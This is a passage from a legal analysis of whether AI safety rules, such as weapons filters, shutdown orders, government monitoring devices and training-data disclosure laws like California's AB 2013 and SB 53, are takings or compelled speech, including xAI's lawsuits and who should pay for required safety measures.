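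Somin sees legitimate arguments for limiting some uses of AI, especially in warfare and surveillance, and says the right approach is to restrict dangerous uses. His objection to taking shares therefore does not apply to a required filter or a ban on certain uses. A company forbidden to answer questions about nerve agents still owns its model and can sell it for other uses.

### A permanent shutdown

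Suppose testers show that a model that cost $1 billion to train gives novices working instructions for a nerve agent. Congress then permanently bans the developer from running the model for customers, but lets it keep the weights. The developer loses far more than Loretto or the growers did, but its takings claim is probably weaker because the government neither occupies nor uses the model.

In another wartime case, the federal government ordered nonessential gold mines to stop work so that their miners and equipment could go to mines that mattered more to the war. A majority of the Supreme Court made the same distinction and found no taking, because the government had never possessed or used the gold mines. Justice John Marshall Harlan objected that the owners were no better off than if the government had seized the mines. The ruling concerned a temporary order, and a permanent ban is harsher.

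The *Lucas* rule on total loss would not apply automatically, because a model is not land. In the eagle feather case, traders could no longer sell their artefacts but could still keep them, transport them and give them away. A developer that is allowed to keep and study its weights is in a similar position. An order to delete the weights would leave the developer with no use of them, and a court might be more willing to require payment.

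A court would therefore probably apply the three factors. The developer's loss would seem enormous measured against the banned model alone, but much smaller measured against the whole company. *Penn Central* favours the wider comparison, since the Court there refused to treat the air above the terminal as a separate piece of property. The developer's expectations would do little to help its claim if its own safety framework had promised to withdraw any model that gave such instructions.

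The government's best precedent is *Miller v. Schoene* (1928). Red cedars in Virginia carried a disease that did them little harm but ruined the fruit and leaves of nearby apple trees. The state ordered owners to cut down infected cedars within two miles of an orchard. It let them keep the wood but paid nothing for the lost trees. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order, reasoning that the state had to either act or let one kind of property destroy another, and that it could save the kind it considered more valuable to the public. Saving lives is at least as good a reason for Congress to ban a model without payment as saving apple trees was for Virginia to destroy cedars.

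The developer can answer that the infected cedars were already harming their neighbours, whereas a model does no harm until someone misuses it, and millions of people may be using it lawfully. The developer can also cite Scalia's account of *Miller* in *Lucas*. Scalia noted that nobody in the older cases had claimed that a rule wiped out the entire value of their land, and the owners of the cedars kept their land. He also warned that a legislature can describe almost any restriction as preventing harm. To avoid paying when a rule wipes out the entire value of land, a state must show that its law already forbade the use. Judges then consider how serious the harm is, how useful the activity is, how easily someone could avoid the harm, and whether others in the same position may continue the activity.

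These questions would help a developer even under the looser three-factor test. The developer's argument would be strong if a $2 million filter could block the dangerous answers, or if four rival models gave the same answers and stayed on sale. But Scalia's demand for proof of a nuisance probably doesn't limit *Miller* outside cases of total loss. As Blackmun pointed out in his dissent in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the *Miller* Court thought it unnecessary to decide whether the cedars were a nuisance at common law.

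Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, notes that takings law sometimes lets a government act in an emergency without paying compensation, and gives states more freedom when they protect public health. He thinks only litigation can settle how far this extends to AI.

If the government had solid evidence that the model was dangerous and no milder measure would work, it would probably owe the developer nothing. The developer's claim gets stronger as the evidence gets weaker. Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act need not expire, and a developer shut down for years over a minor fault would have a serious claim. Even a temporary shutdown could require payment, because a taking does not have to be permanent. But a developer would struggle to win compensation for a 45-day order under the FRONTIER Act, since a court would weigh a few weeks' lost sales against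 an apparent risk to life.

The education company that built its tutor on the banned model would have almost no claim. In 1923 the Supreme Court heard the case of a company that lost a contract to buy steel at a good price when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's output for the First World War. The Court held that the government had taken the steel but not the buyer's contract. The education company has likewise lost only the benefit of its contract with the developer, so its best protection is a term in that contract covering such a loss.

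### What a company gets if it wins

A company that proves a taking usually gets money while the rule stays in force. The federal Tucker Act lets a company sue the United States for compensation, and claims above $10,000 go to the Court of Federal Claims. Compensation is usually the property's market value when the government took it. Since companies can already sue for compensation this way, the AI Kill Switch Act would not be unconstitutional just because it has no compensation clause.

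Claims against state and local governments follow different rules. A Pennsylvania township required anyone with a graveyard on their land to let the public in during the day, and Rose Knick, a farm owner, objected. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court held five to four that an owner can go to federal court as soon as a local government takes property without paying. Under an earlier ruling, she would have had to seek payment through the state's procedures first. The Court added that courts generally have no reason to block a rule if the owner can get compensation afterwards. A state itself is usually immune from claims for damages in federal court, so a developer seeking payment from California would normally have to sue in California's own courts.

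Payment is the usual remedy for a taking, but the owners in the Court's two best-known recent takings cases sought other relief. The Hornes used the Fifth Amendment as a defence against their fine, and the Court held that they did not have to pay the fine first and claim compensation later. The growers in *Cedar Point* asked for an order stopping California from enforcing its rule, and the Court let their case go forward. A developer that refused to hand over a tenth of its computing might therefore try to defeat the penalty altogether. It could not count on success, because the Hornes were unusual in being both growers and packers of raisins.

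Congress could reduce this risk by writing a claims procedure into the law. Musser recommends one for rules that expose company secrets, because it makes a court less likely to strike down the whole statute. The same precaution makes sense for rules that require a government monitoring device or a reserved share of computing. If the procedure is quick and the compensation fair, a developer has little excuse to keep the device out while the payment is in dispute.

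### The European "fair balance"

The European Convention on Human Rights protects the peaceful enjoyment of possessions by companies as well as people. It distinguishes depriving someone of property from controlling how they use it. In either case, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the state struck a "fair balance" between the general interest and the owner's rights. A state that deprives an owner of property must normally pay an amount reasonably related to its value. When the state only controls its use, payment is one consideration among several, and often the state need not pay.

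In *Fredin v. Sweden* (1991), officials revoked a family's permit to dig gravel, which ended the business on that site. The court treated this as a control on the use of property and found no violation, although Sweden paid no compensation. When the family made its main investments, the law already allowed officials to revoke old permits, and officials gave the family several years to wind up the business. An American court would have addressed the same question by considering the family's investment-backed expectations.

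The EU's AI Act must also respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires fair compensation for anyone deprived of possessions but lets the law regulate their use in the general interest. In *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), which closely resembled the case of the Virginia cedars, British authorities had ordered fish farms to destroy stock during outbreaks of disease. The EU's Court of Justice held that EU law did not require the authorities to compensate the owners.

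| Measure | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that the developer owns and runs | Three-factor test; payment very unlikely | Control on use; payment very unlikely |
| Government device on company servers | Physical occupation; payment likely but small | Probably a control on use; payment only if the burden is excessive |
| Inspectors on the premises | Right of entry, with exceptions for warrants and licences; payment unlikely | Probably a control on use; payment unlikely |
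| A tenth of computing power for the government | Use by the government; payment likely | Closer to deprivation; payment likely |
| Permanent shutdown | Three-factor test; payment unlikely if the danger is well proved | Probably a control on use; payment depends on the danger, the loss and the notice given |

A control on use can still be excessive. In *Vékony v. Hungary* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that a family had borne an excessive burden. Hungary had created a tobacco monopoly, and the family's grocery lost its right to sell cigarettes, with no compensation and no real chance to keep the trade.

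European governments can often lower the risk of owing compensation by giving a company time to adapt, as Sweden did with the gravel pit. That works for a filter or a new logging duty, but not when a model is giving out instructions for nerve agents and the regulator needs it switched off the same day. To defend an immediate shutdown without compensation, the regulator would have to rely mainly on its evidence of the danger.

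## Orders to disclose: trade secrets and compelled speech

Requiring a developer to disclose a safety measure can carry more constitutional risk than requiring it to adopt one, even when disclosure costs far less. A filter that blocks nerve-agent recipes might cost $2 million a year to run, while publishing a description of it would cost almost nothing. Running the filter leaves the developer's property intact, but if the description reveals a trade secret, meaning valuable information the developer has taken steps to hide from competitors, the developer loses that secret for good. An order to publish also compels the company to speak, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it.

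AI companies have few ways other than trade secrecy to protect what they know. As Musser explains, copyright requires a human author, while a model's weights come out of a mathematical process. Patents cover some inventions but not abstract ideas, such as the outline of a new algorithm. Most progress comes from better data, more computing and practical know-how, and companies usually protect these improvements as trade secrets. A patent holder can publish its invention and still sue anyone who copies it, but a company that publishes a trade secret has no claim against competitors who learn it that way.

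Even a partial disclosure can help an attacker. If the developer of the chemistry tutor's model named the websites it collects lessons from, someone could plant false safety advice there for the next model to learn.

### Pesticide data and a promise of secrecy

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it needed to register its pesticides. Federal law let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) use that data to evaluate competitors' products and, from 1978, release much of it to the public.

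The Court looked first at state law, which creates most property rights. Missouri treated trade secrets as property, and an owner can sell a secret or put it in a trust, as with a house. But a secret has value as property only while competitors don't have it, so the Court thought it irrelevant that Monsanto could still use the data after others had seen them.

Whether the government had taken the data depended on what the law promised when Monsanto submitted them.

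| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said | Would publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about whether the EPA could publish safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA could not publish trade secrets or use them for a competitor without consent | Yes, if Monsanto had marked the data as secret and did not receive adequate payment |
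| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA could publish most safety data, and could use them for competitors after a set period | No |

Only the 1972 law gave Monsanto a reasonable expectation that the agency would keep its secrets. Before then, a criminal statute punished officials who released trade secrets without authority, but the Court did not read the statute as a promise that Congress would never authorise their release. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed on this point and would have treated publication of the oldest data as a taking too.

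After 1978 Monsanto knew the terms and kept applying for registrations, but it argued that the government could not make a company give up property to get a licence. The Court answered that handing over data in exchange for a registration "can hardly be called a taking" if the company knows the conditions and they are rationally related to a legitimate public interest. This test is much easier to satisfy than the nexus and proportionality tests for building permits. A licence for frontier models could probably require developers to submit weapons-test results on the same terms. A law that made every chatbot company publish its methods would be harder to defend this way, as would compulsory inspections of all such companies.

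Congress had also required a competitor that relied on Monsanto's data to offer payment. If the two companies could not agree on the amount, either could start binding arbitration, and a company that refused to take part lost its claim against the competitor. The government owed Monsanto only the part of the data's lost market value that the award did not cover. If the arbitrator awarded $4 million for a $6 million loss, for example, Monsanto could sue the United States for the other $2 million under the Tucker Act. Because this remedy existed, the Court held that a lower court had been wrong to block the EPA from using the law. The Court did not decide whether the arbitration scheme was constitutional, since no arbitration had taken place.

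### Cigarette recipes

Massachusetts required tobacco companies to disclose their formulas and offered them no way to claim payment. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down the whole statute. Musser knows of no other case in which a court has invalidated an entire law for taking trade secrets.

The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publication destroys a secret completely, so it is automatically a taking, like a rule that leaves land with no economic use. The other would have limited that automatic rule to land, but thought the law failed the three-factor test from *Penn Central*.

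If the first judge was right, a state would have to pay whenever it forced an AI developer to publish a real trade secret, however much the public gained. The second judge's approach would let a court consider whether the developer should have expected the rule. Justice Scalia's remark in *Lucas* that owners of goods should expect new rules supports the second approach. But *Monsanto* makes even that approach risky for a state, because the Court measured the loss against the secret alone. A developer worth $900 billion that had to publish one prized method of cleaning data would have lost all of the property at issue, even if its share price barely moved.

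### California's training data law

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems offered to the public to post a summary of their training data. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models released since 2022. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the twelve topics a summary must address, including the datasets' sources or owners, their rough size, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted work. The law has no exception for trade secrets.

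xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, sued three days before the law took effect. Its complaint called AB 2013 "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, reports. The company claimed that the law took its property without payment, compelled it to speak and was too vague to follow. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order blocking the law while the case continued.

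On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that a dataset could in theory be a trade secret, but found that xAI had written mostly about the AI industry in general. xAI never alleged that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way, and it conceded that many companies' datasets overlap. The day after suing, it had posted a short summary of its training data that it said gave away no secrets. If a summary like that satisfies the law, complying would not take any trade secrets from xAI.

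Under the ruling, a stronger claim could therefore still succeed. The description "public web pages collected since 2019" is of almost no use to a competitor, but a list of 300 licensed chemistry journals, with the weight each carries in training, might save it months of work. A company can usually show a judge such details under seal, so proving that a secret exists need not make it public.

Bernal also rejected the vagueness claim at this stage. The phrase "high-level summary" is loose, but a precise list of topics follows it. xAI claimed the word "dataset" was unclear, but had used it without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

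OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted summaries, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). CAIDP supports the law partly because it argues that removing dangerous material from training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of AI for chemical and biological weapons, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done this without disclosure. AB 2013 helps a little, since a summary must mention any cleaning of the data and its purpose. But a developer could truthfully write that it removed dangerous material even if it removed very little. A government inspector who examined the data in confidence would learn far more, without the developer having to publish a guide to what it considers dangerous.

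### Musser's advice and SB 53

Musser makes four proposals for lawmakers who want information from AI companies without losing in court. The first is to stop treating transparency as the answer to every problem and to consider performance standards or liability instead. He suggests that companies might prefer a numerical fairness rule to revealing their training data. But he reports a proof that no algorithm can satisfy several common definitions of fairness at once when groups have different underlying rates of reoffending. Performance rules for weapons are also difficult to write because the danger is so hard to measure, so transparency was a reasonable place for California to start with SB 53.

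His second proposal, based on *Monsanto*, is that the law should not promise to keep secret the information a company must submit to get a licence, so that officials can publish it later if the public needs it. Scholars disagree about whether this is enough, since some think making a company give up a secret for a licence is an unconstitutional condition.

SB 53 mostly does the opposite. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The statute also exempts incident reports and internal-use risk summaries from California's public-records law.

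The redactions remove most of the takings risk, because the state never forces a developer to publish a real secret. They also let the developer make the first decision about what to hide. A company could black out a weapons test that went badly and cite public safety, and readers couldn't tell whether the reason was genuine. The Attorney General could compare the redacted and unredacted versions in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect the company.

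The confidential reports cause little trouble while they stay in the state's files, because information disclosed only to officials remains a trade secret. If California later decided to publish them, a developer would argue that the exemption was a promise of confidentiality, as in the 1972 pesticide law. The state could reply that the exemption only lets officials refuse public requests for the reports, whereas the pesticide law forbade the EPA to publish trade secrets. California could avoid this dispute by deciding now when it will release a report, perhaps a year after the developer has fixed the fault.

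Incident reports should get some promise of secrecy. A developer that expects its report to be made public will put less in it, and officials need the embarrassing details most. The 1978 pesticide law offers a better compromise than full disclosure. It let the EPA give safety data to qualified people who asked, but not to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. It also kept manufacturing processes secret unless the agency found disclosure necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk. An AI law could let regulators share test methods on similar terms with vetted researchers but not with other developers.

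Third, Musser would let companies claim payment through a separate procedure such as arbitration. SB 53 has no such procedure and hardly needs one, because developers can redact their secrets. AB 2013 allows neither claims nor redactions, so if xAI or another developer proves that it must reveal something valuable, a court could strike the law down, as happened to the Massachusetts tobacco law. A claims procedure would also show legislators how much a disclosure would cost. If an arbitrator valued a data-cleaning method at $50 million, legislators might decide that the public could do without the disclosure.

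Finally, Musser proposes preparing for litigation and relying on the emergency and public-health arguments against compensation. Those arguments fit a requirement to publish weapons tests better than they fit AB 2013, whose stated purpose is to help people choose between AI products.

### When the state may require a factual statement

A successful free speech claim is more dangerous to a disclosure law than a successful takings claim. The government can remedy a taking by compensating the company, but if the law violates the company's right to free speech, the company would not have to publish even if it were compensated. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a court might apply.

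| Test | What the law must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | It is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws pass | Reports on how a social media company handles hate speech and misinformation |
| *Central Hudson* | It directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary | Training data summaries, in Bernal's view |
| *Zauderer* | The statement is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome; most laws pass | Country-of-origin labels on meat |

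*Zauderer* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The Supreme Court let the state require him to add that they might still owe costs. For years, courts generally applied the lenient test from that case to factual statements that the government required businesses to make.

The Court made the test less predictable in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post notices about services that included abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because abortion is a controversial topic.

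Lower courts have since disagreed about how controversial a required disclosure can be. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, allowed a city to make shops warn customers about carrying phones in their pockets. Courts later rejected cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the risk. The Ninth Circuit also blocked a California law that made online companies report on the dangers their products posed to children, partly because the law required them to give opinions about what was harmful.

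Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about a product and not to force a company to adopt the government's view of a disputed question. For example, an order might require a developer to publish that testers made 3,000 attempts to get a nerve-agent recipe and succeeded twice. An order to declare its model a danger to society would be much harder to defend.

By this standard, SB 53 is more vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge than AB 2013, although the redactions it allows make it safer from a takings claim. Its frameworks and risk assessments require judgment, and a developer could compare them to the reports on dangers to children. California has a good answer, which is that SB 53 mainly requires a company to describe its own practices and lets it choose how much risk to accept. People also disagree less about whether mass poisoning is harmful than about which videos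 are bad for teenagers.

In xAI's case, Bernal treated the training data summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare products. He found nothing in the law suggesting that California wanted to change the output of xAI's models. He was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, so he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test. He found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but not that it was likely to win. Evidence that the summaries are of little use to customers, or include more than customers need, could still change the result.

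xAI appealed, arguing that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. On California's side, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) compared the summaries with an ingredient label and asked the court to apply *Zauderer*. The comparison is fair for a list of sources, though a food company must list ingredients without publishing its recipe, and the two are harder to separate in a detailed account of training data.

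Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case at the hearing on 18 November 2026 and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. If it rules for California under *Zauderer*, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act will be easier to defend. If it decides only that xAI has not yet produced enough evidence, other developers will have good reason to bring similar challenges with more evidence.

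### Is training or filtering a model a form of speech?

A developer could argue that an order to filter its model's answers interferes with the company's expression, even though the order does not make the company publish anything. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

The argument for protecting algorithms draws on a case from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program and objected to export rules that required a licence before he could publish it or discuss it at conferences. A federal district court agreed that software can be speech. The appeals court did not extend that view to object code, the form of a program that only a machine reads. The dispute ended before the Supreme Court could rule, and the appeal decision binds no other court. Weights resemble object code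 in that nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers.

Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment also protects text that people create with a model, as it protects what they write with any other tool, but gives the model no rights of its own. A law that stopped the chemistry tutor from discussing the history of gas warfare would therefore restrict its pupils' speech. A law requiring a filter that blocked only working instructions for a nerve agent would restrict their speech far less and have a much stronger justification. It should survive a First Amendment challenge if legislators define the forbidden instructions narrowly enough to exclude textbook material.

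The same paper argues that courts would probably accept a requirement to get approval before releasing a model, even if models count as speech, because an approval process can include procedural safeguards. Secrecy orders for AI research would face a much harder test, since the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, describes the analysis as a starting point. The favourable view of approvals depends heavily on how a law is written, because courts that allow licences for speech usually require clear criteria and a quick route to a judge. The FRONTIER Act would let an official halt a model for up to 45 days before a court could review most objections. A developer that persuaded a judge to treat its model as speech would have a serious argument against that delay.

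xAI took the argument about expression further in a suit against Colorado in April 2026. A 2024 state law required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. xAI claimed that developing a model is an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, and that the law would force it to change its training data and instructions to suit the state's opinions.

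The company relied on two Supreme Court cases (Cahill, 2026, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*). In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to show as expression. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), it held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. The comparison with these cases has some force for a chatbot's answers about politics, but it is weak for a system that ranks loan applicants, because the state would be regulating a lending decision, and lenders have never had a free-speech right to discriminate.

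xAI also argued that the law was vague, regulated business outside Colorado and denied equal protection, since it exempted efforts to increase diversity. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, its first step in court against a state AI law. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge approved an agreement to pause enforcement, which Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) describes. The state's Attorney General would bring no case over violations that took place before a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, or within 14 days after it.

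Colorado's legislature then repealed the law and replaced it with a version due to take effect on 1 January 2027, as LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports. xAI never had to obey the original law, but it did not get a ruling that training is speech. Before the new law passed, Rocky Mountain Voice reported that a draft would require companies to tell people when AI helps make an important decision about them and to explain an unfavourable result within 30 days. Those duties also compel speech, but they should be easier to defend because they require a company to state facts about its own transactions, such as why a lender refused a loan.

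In July 2026 xAI challenged a Minnesota ban on nudification technology, which directly limits what its systems produce and carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. On 4 September a federal judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed, but the appeals court could uphold the refusal on the delay alone, without deciding whether the First Amendment protects images made with the technology.

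## Who should pay for required safety measures

American courts will rarely make a government pay for a company's weapons filter or kill switch, but Congress can choose to pay for either. Whether Congress should pay depends on what is fair and on how the choice of who pays affects which systems companies build.

The fullest argument for paying is about state governments. In *The Political Economy of Cooperative Federalism*, Hills (1998), then a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that the federal government should buy states' help as it buys trucks from defence contractors. He agrees with the Supreme Court that Congress may not order states to carry out federal policy, but thinks the Court justified this rule poorly. For instance, the Court worried that voters would blame the wrong government, but they could do so just as easily when a state runs a federal programme in return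 for a grant, which the Court allows.

### The case for buying help from states

Hills argues that Congress doesn't need to give states orders because it can pay them. A federal grant with conditions works like a fee for a service. A state that accepts the grant shows that the money is worth more to it than the work costs, and Hills expects competition among states, cities and counties to keep their prices reasonable.

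Bargaining also shows which government should do the work, without a judge having to decide how much federal interference is too much. Hills uses the example of finding sites for radioactive waste. Federal experts may be better at setting technical standards, while state politicians may be better at calming angry neighbours, and nobody can measure either advantage exactly. Suppose the job would cost the federal government $10 million, counting political trouble as well as money, but would cost a state only $7 million. Any payment between those sums leaves both better off. If the state's cost were $12 million, it would refuse anything Congress was willing to offer, and federal staff should do the job.

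An order can also discourage people from creating what the government wants to use. If a king seizes corn whenever he needs it, farmers will grow less. If the government made landfill owners store other people's radioactive waste for nothing, investors would build fewer landfills and the shortage would get worse. Hills thinks state governments could decline in a similar way, because fewer capable people would run for state office if the federal government controlled what the office did. He admits that the evidence is limited, and that a burden as small as the handgun checks in *Printz* would have had little effect.

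Finally, Hills argues that orders are unfair because they place the cost on whoever is able to do the work, even if someone else caused the need for it. Landfill owners did not produce the radioactive waste, and sheriffs did not create the need to check gun buyers. Charging county sheriffs for the checks reflects neither who created the need nor who is most able to pay. Congress could tax the manufacture or sale of guns if it wanted the people who create the need to pay, or use a progressive income tax if it cared more about ability to pay.

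### How far the comparison with property goes

Hills would protect states more strongly than the Fifth Amendment protects landowners. A government that needs a house for a road can force the owner to sell at market value, but a state can refuse to inspect AI developers no matter what Congress offers. In *Printz*, Justice David Souter suggested that Congress might be able to command local officials if it paid fair value.

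Hills replies that courts could never work out how much compensation is due. One sheriff might spend little money on handgun checks but lose a great deal of goodwill among voters who own guns. Another county might have wanted the checks anyway and would lose nothing. It is also unclear whether the payment should cover the sheriff's expenses or the much larger sum that a federal agency would have spent doing the checks itself.

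This difficulty is much smaller with an AI company, because computing has a market price and the company's main loss is money. Imposing the requirement first and paying afterwards is therefore more practical with companies than with states. The Defense Production Act already works roughly this way when the government puts its orders ahead of other customers'.

The comparison has a more important limit for safety mandates. Hills makes an exception for laws that require an organisation to bear the costs of its own activity, such as laws requiring scrubbers in smokestacks or safety devices on consumer products. Congress can require a city that runs a sewage works to treat the sewage before releasing it into a river, without paying for the treatment. The law stops the city from polluting the river, and the city can always release less sewage. An AI company that must block nerve-agent recipes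 is in the same position, so Hills's theory gives it no claim to payment.

### When the seller creates the danger

The case for buying safety measures instead of ordering them is also weaker when the seller is an AI developer. Congress could offer 30 developers $2 million a year each to run weapons filters, but the companies that decline may well include the ones that care least about safety. Federal inspectors can do the work if a state refuses to inspect developers, but if a developer refuses to filter its model, no federal employee can install a filter on its servers without an order.

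The government would also learn less from a developer's asking price than from a state's. A state's price reflects what the work would cost the state and its voters, but a developer's would leave out most of the harm to a poisoner's potential victims, because the developer wouldn't pay for it. A reckless developer might even get more public money than a careful one, since a company that already runs a good filter couldn't charge the government for adding one.

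A filter requirement discourages investment, but some of the products it discourages aren't worth having. Suppose a chatbot would bring its owner $1.5 million a year in profit, and only a filter costing $2 million a year would make it safe. If the owner has to pay for the filter, it won't launch the chatbot. That is the right result, because the safe version costs more than it is worth. If the government pays, the owner launches the chatbot and society loses $500,000 a year.

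It is also usually fair for the developer to pay, because it chose to train and sell the model. Hills notes that landfill owners can raise their prices as far as their customers will bear, and an AI company can pass on some of its costs in the same way. For a model with 4 million paying users, a filter that costs $2 million a year comes to 50 cents per user. It seems fairer to charge those users than to tax people who never use a chatbot.

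Some orders to AI companies would still resemble the landfill case. Suppose one developer employs the best chemical-weapons testers in the industry, and a new law makes it examine its rivals' models for free. It would bear the expense because it had the experts, although its rivals had created the danger. Every developer would then have a reason to employ fewer experts. The same applies to an order to lend a tenth of a company's computers to a federal laboratory. In both cases the government is using what the company has built, whereas a filter rule stops the company from causing harm. Courts would probably require payment for the computers but might not for the testers' time, though the argument for paying is just as strong.

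### Does paying make governments more careful?

Justice Alito argued in *Murphy* that Congress should face the cost of its own programmes, and Hills relies on Congress to buy only what is worth the price. Both arguments assume that governments respond to costs as firms do. A firm earns less profit when it pays more for something, but Daryl Levinson (2000) argues in *Making Government Pay* that governments respond to political incentives instead, so a large bill matters to officials only if it loses them support.

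If the government paid $60 million for the yearly tests of 30 frontier models, the cost to each of 150 million taxpayers would be 40 cents, which nobody would notice at an election. Thirty developers that each had to pay $2 million would notice, and they would hire lobbyists to point out any useless test. If the government reimbursed them, they might stop objecting, and a wasteful test could survive for years.

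This doubt is more persuasive about Congress than about an agency with a fixed budget. An agency that spends $60 million of its $100 million annual budget on testing has $40 million left for everything else, including investigating accidents. Its officials would have to decide which work mattered more, although they might still choose whatever would get the best news coverage.

A duty to pay can also push a government towards a worse alternative. *Commandeering and Its Alternatives* (Siegel, 2006) develops Justice White's objection in *New York* that a Congress unable to command states may displace their laws instead. Siegel accepts that the ban on commands makes Congress bear more of the cost of its programmes. But he argues that displacement usually takes more control away from states than a command would, so the ban can hurt the states it is meant to protect.

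Siegel would replace the flat ban with a standard based on whether an order would confuse voters about whom to blame, how easily Congress could displace state law instead, and how much the order would cost the state. By that standard, the Court should have upheld the radioactive waste law, because Congress could realistically have displaced state law in that field. *Printz* remains a close case, since Congress had no quick way to do without local officials.

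Siegel says it is an empirical question how often the ban leads to displacement, and recent AI politics offer him little support. Congress can displace state AI laws. An essay in Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, also argues this, but it opposes broad displacement without a federal standard. However, the people who want to displace these laws mostly object to the laws themselves, so they would still object if Congress could order states to inspect developers.

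The same reasoning is a stronger objection to paying companies for every safety measure. Suppose a $2 million filter would make a model safe, while a ban would cost its developer $50 million. If the government had to pay for the filter but could impose the ban for nothing, an agency short of money would have reason to choose the ban. The developer would then lose $50 million because of a rule meant to protect it, instead of the $2 million it would have spent if ordered to install the filter without compensation.

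### Two tests of when to compensate

In a 1967 article, the law professor Frank Michelman proposed a way to decide when a government should compensate people who lose from its actions. It compares three amounts:

- the net gain from the measure, meaning its benefits minus the losses it causes
- settlement costs, which are the costs of working out who lost what and arranging payment
- demoralisation costs, which include the distress of people who lose without payment and the investment that others abandon because they fear the same treatment

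The payment itself moves money from taxpayers to the loser without using it up, so it is not a settlement cost. The government should pay if the settlement cost is lower than the demoralisation cost, and not if it is higher. If the net gain is smaller than both costs, the government should drop the measure.

Suppose that ordering one developer to lend its computers to a federal laboratory would bring a net gain of $30 million. Without payment, the order would deter $20 million of investment, while arranging payment would cost $1 million, so the government should pay. But if a filter rule applied to 5,000 operators, settling their claims at $5,000 each would cost $25 million. If everyone had expected the rule for years, imposing it without payment might deter only $1 million of investment, so the operators should bear their own costs.

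Under Michelman's test of fairness, refusing compensation is fair if the person who loses ought to be able to see that, in the long run, people like them do better under a consistent practice of not paying than under one of paying. A developer that pays for its own filter doesn't have to pay taxes for everyone else's. It also benefits when its rivals' filters prevent a disaster that would have damaged the whole industry, so it has little to complain about. The developer that has to lend its computers while its rivals keep theirs gets no such benefit.

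Levinson considers the conventional fairness arguments for compensation contestable and incomplete. Michelman's test leaves open who counts as "people like them". A start-up with a year's money left may care little about the long run, and a rule that is fair to large developers could still put it out of business. But its chatbot can do as much harm as theirs, so its size is a poor reason to compensate it for safety measures.

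### How compensation can encourage dangerous projects

Michelman counts investment that people abandon because they fear losing it. Economists also worry about investment that people make only because someone else will cover the loss. In *The Taking of Land*, Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984) found that if the government's decision to take land doesn't depend on how the owner uses it, paying no compensation is efficient and paying full compensation is not.

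Suppose an AI company can spend $100 million to build a system that would be worth $130 million if it is safe. The system has a 40% chance of turning out to be dangerous, in which case the government will ban it before it does any harm. Its expected value is therefore 60% of $130 million, or $78 million. Without compensation for a ban, the company won't build it, which is also the right decision for society because the project costs more than it is worth on average.

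If the government promises to pay the system's full value after a ban, the company receives $130 million whether or not a ban comes, so it builds the system and makes a $30 million profit. Taxpayers pay $52 million on average, which leaves an expected social loss of $22 million.

| Payment after a ban | Company's expected income | Does it build? | Expected result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
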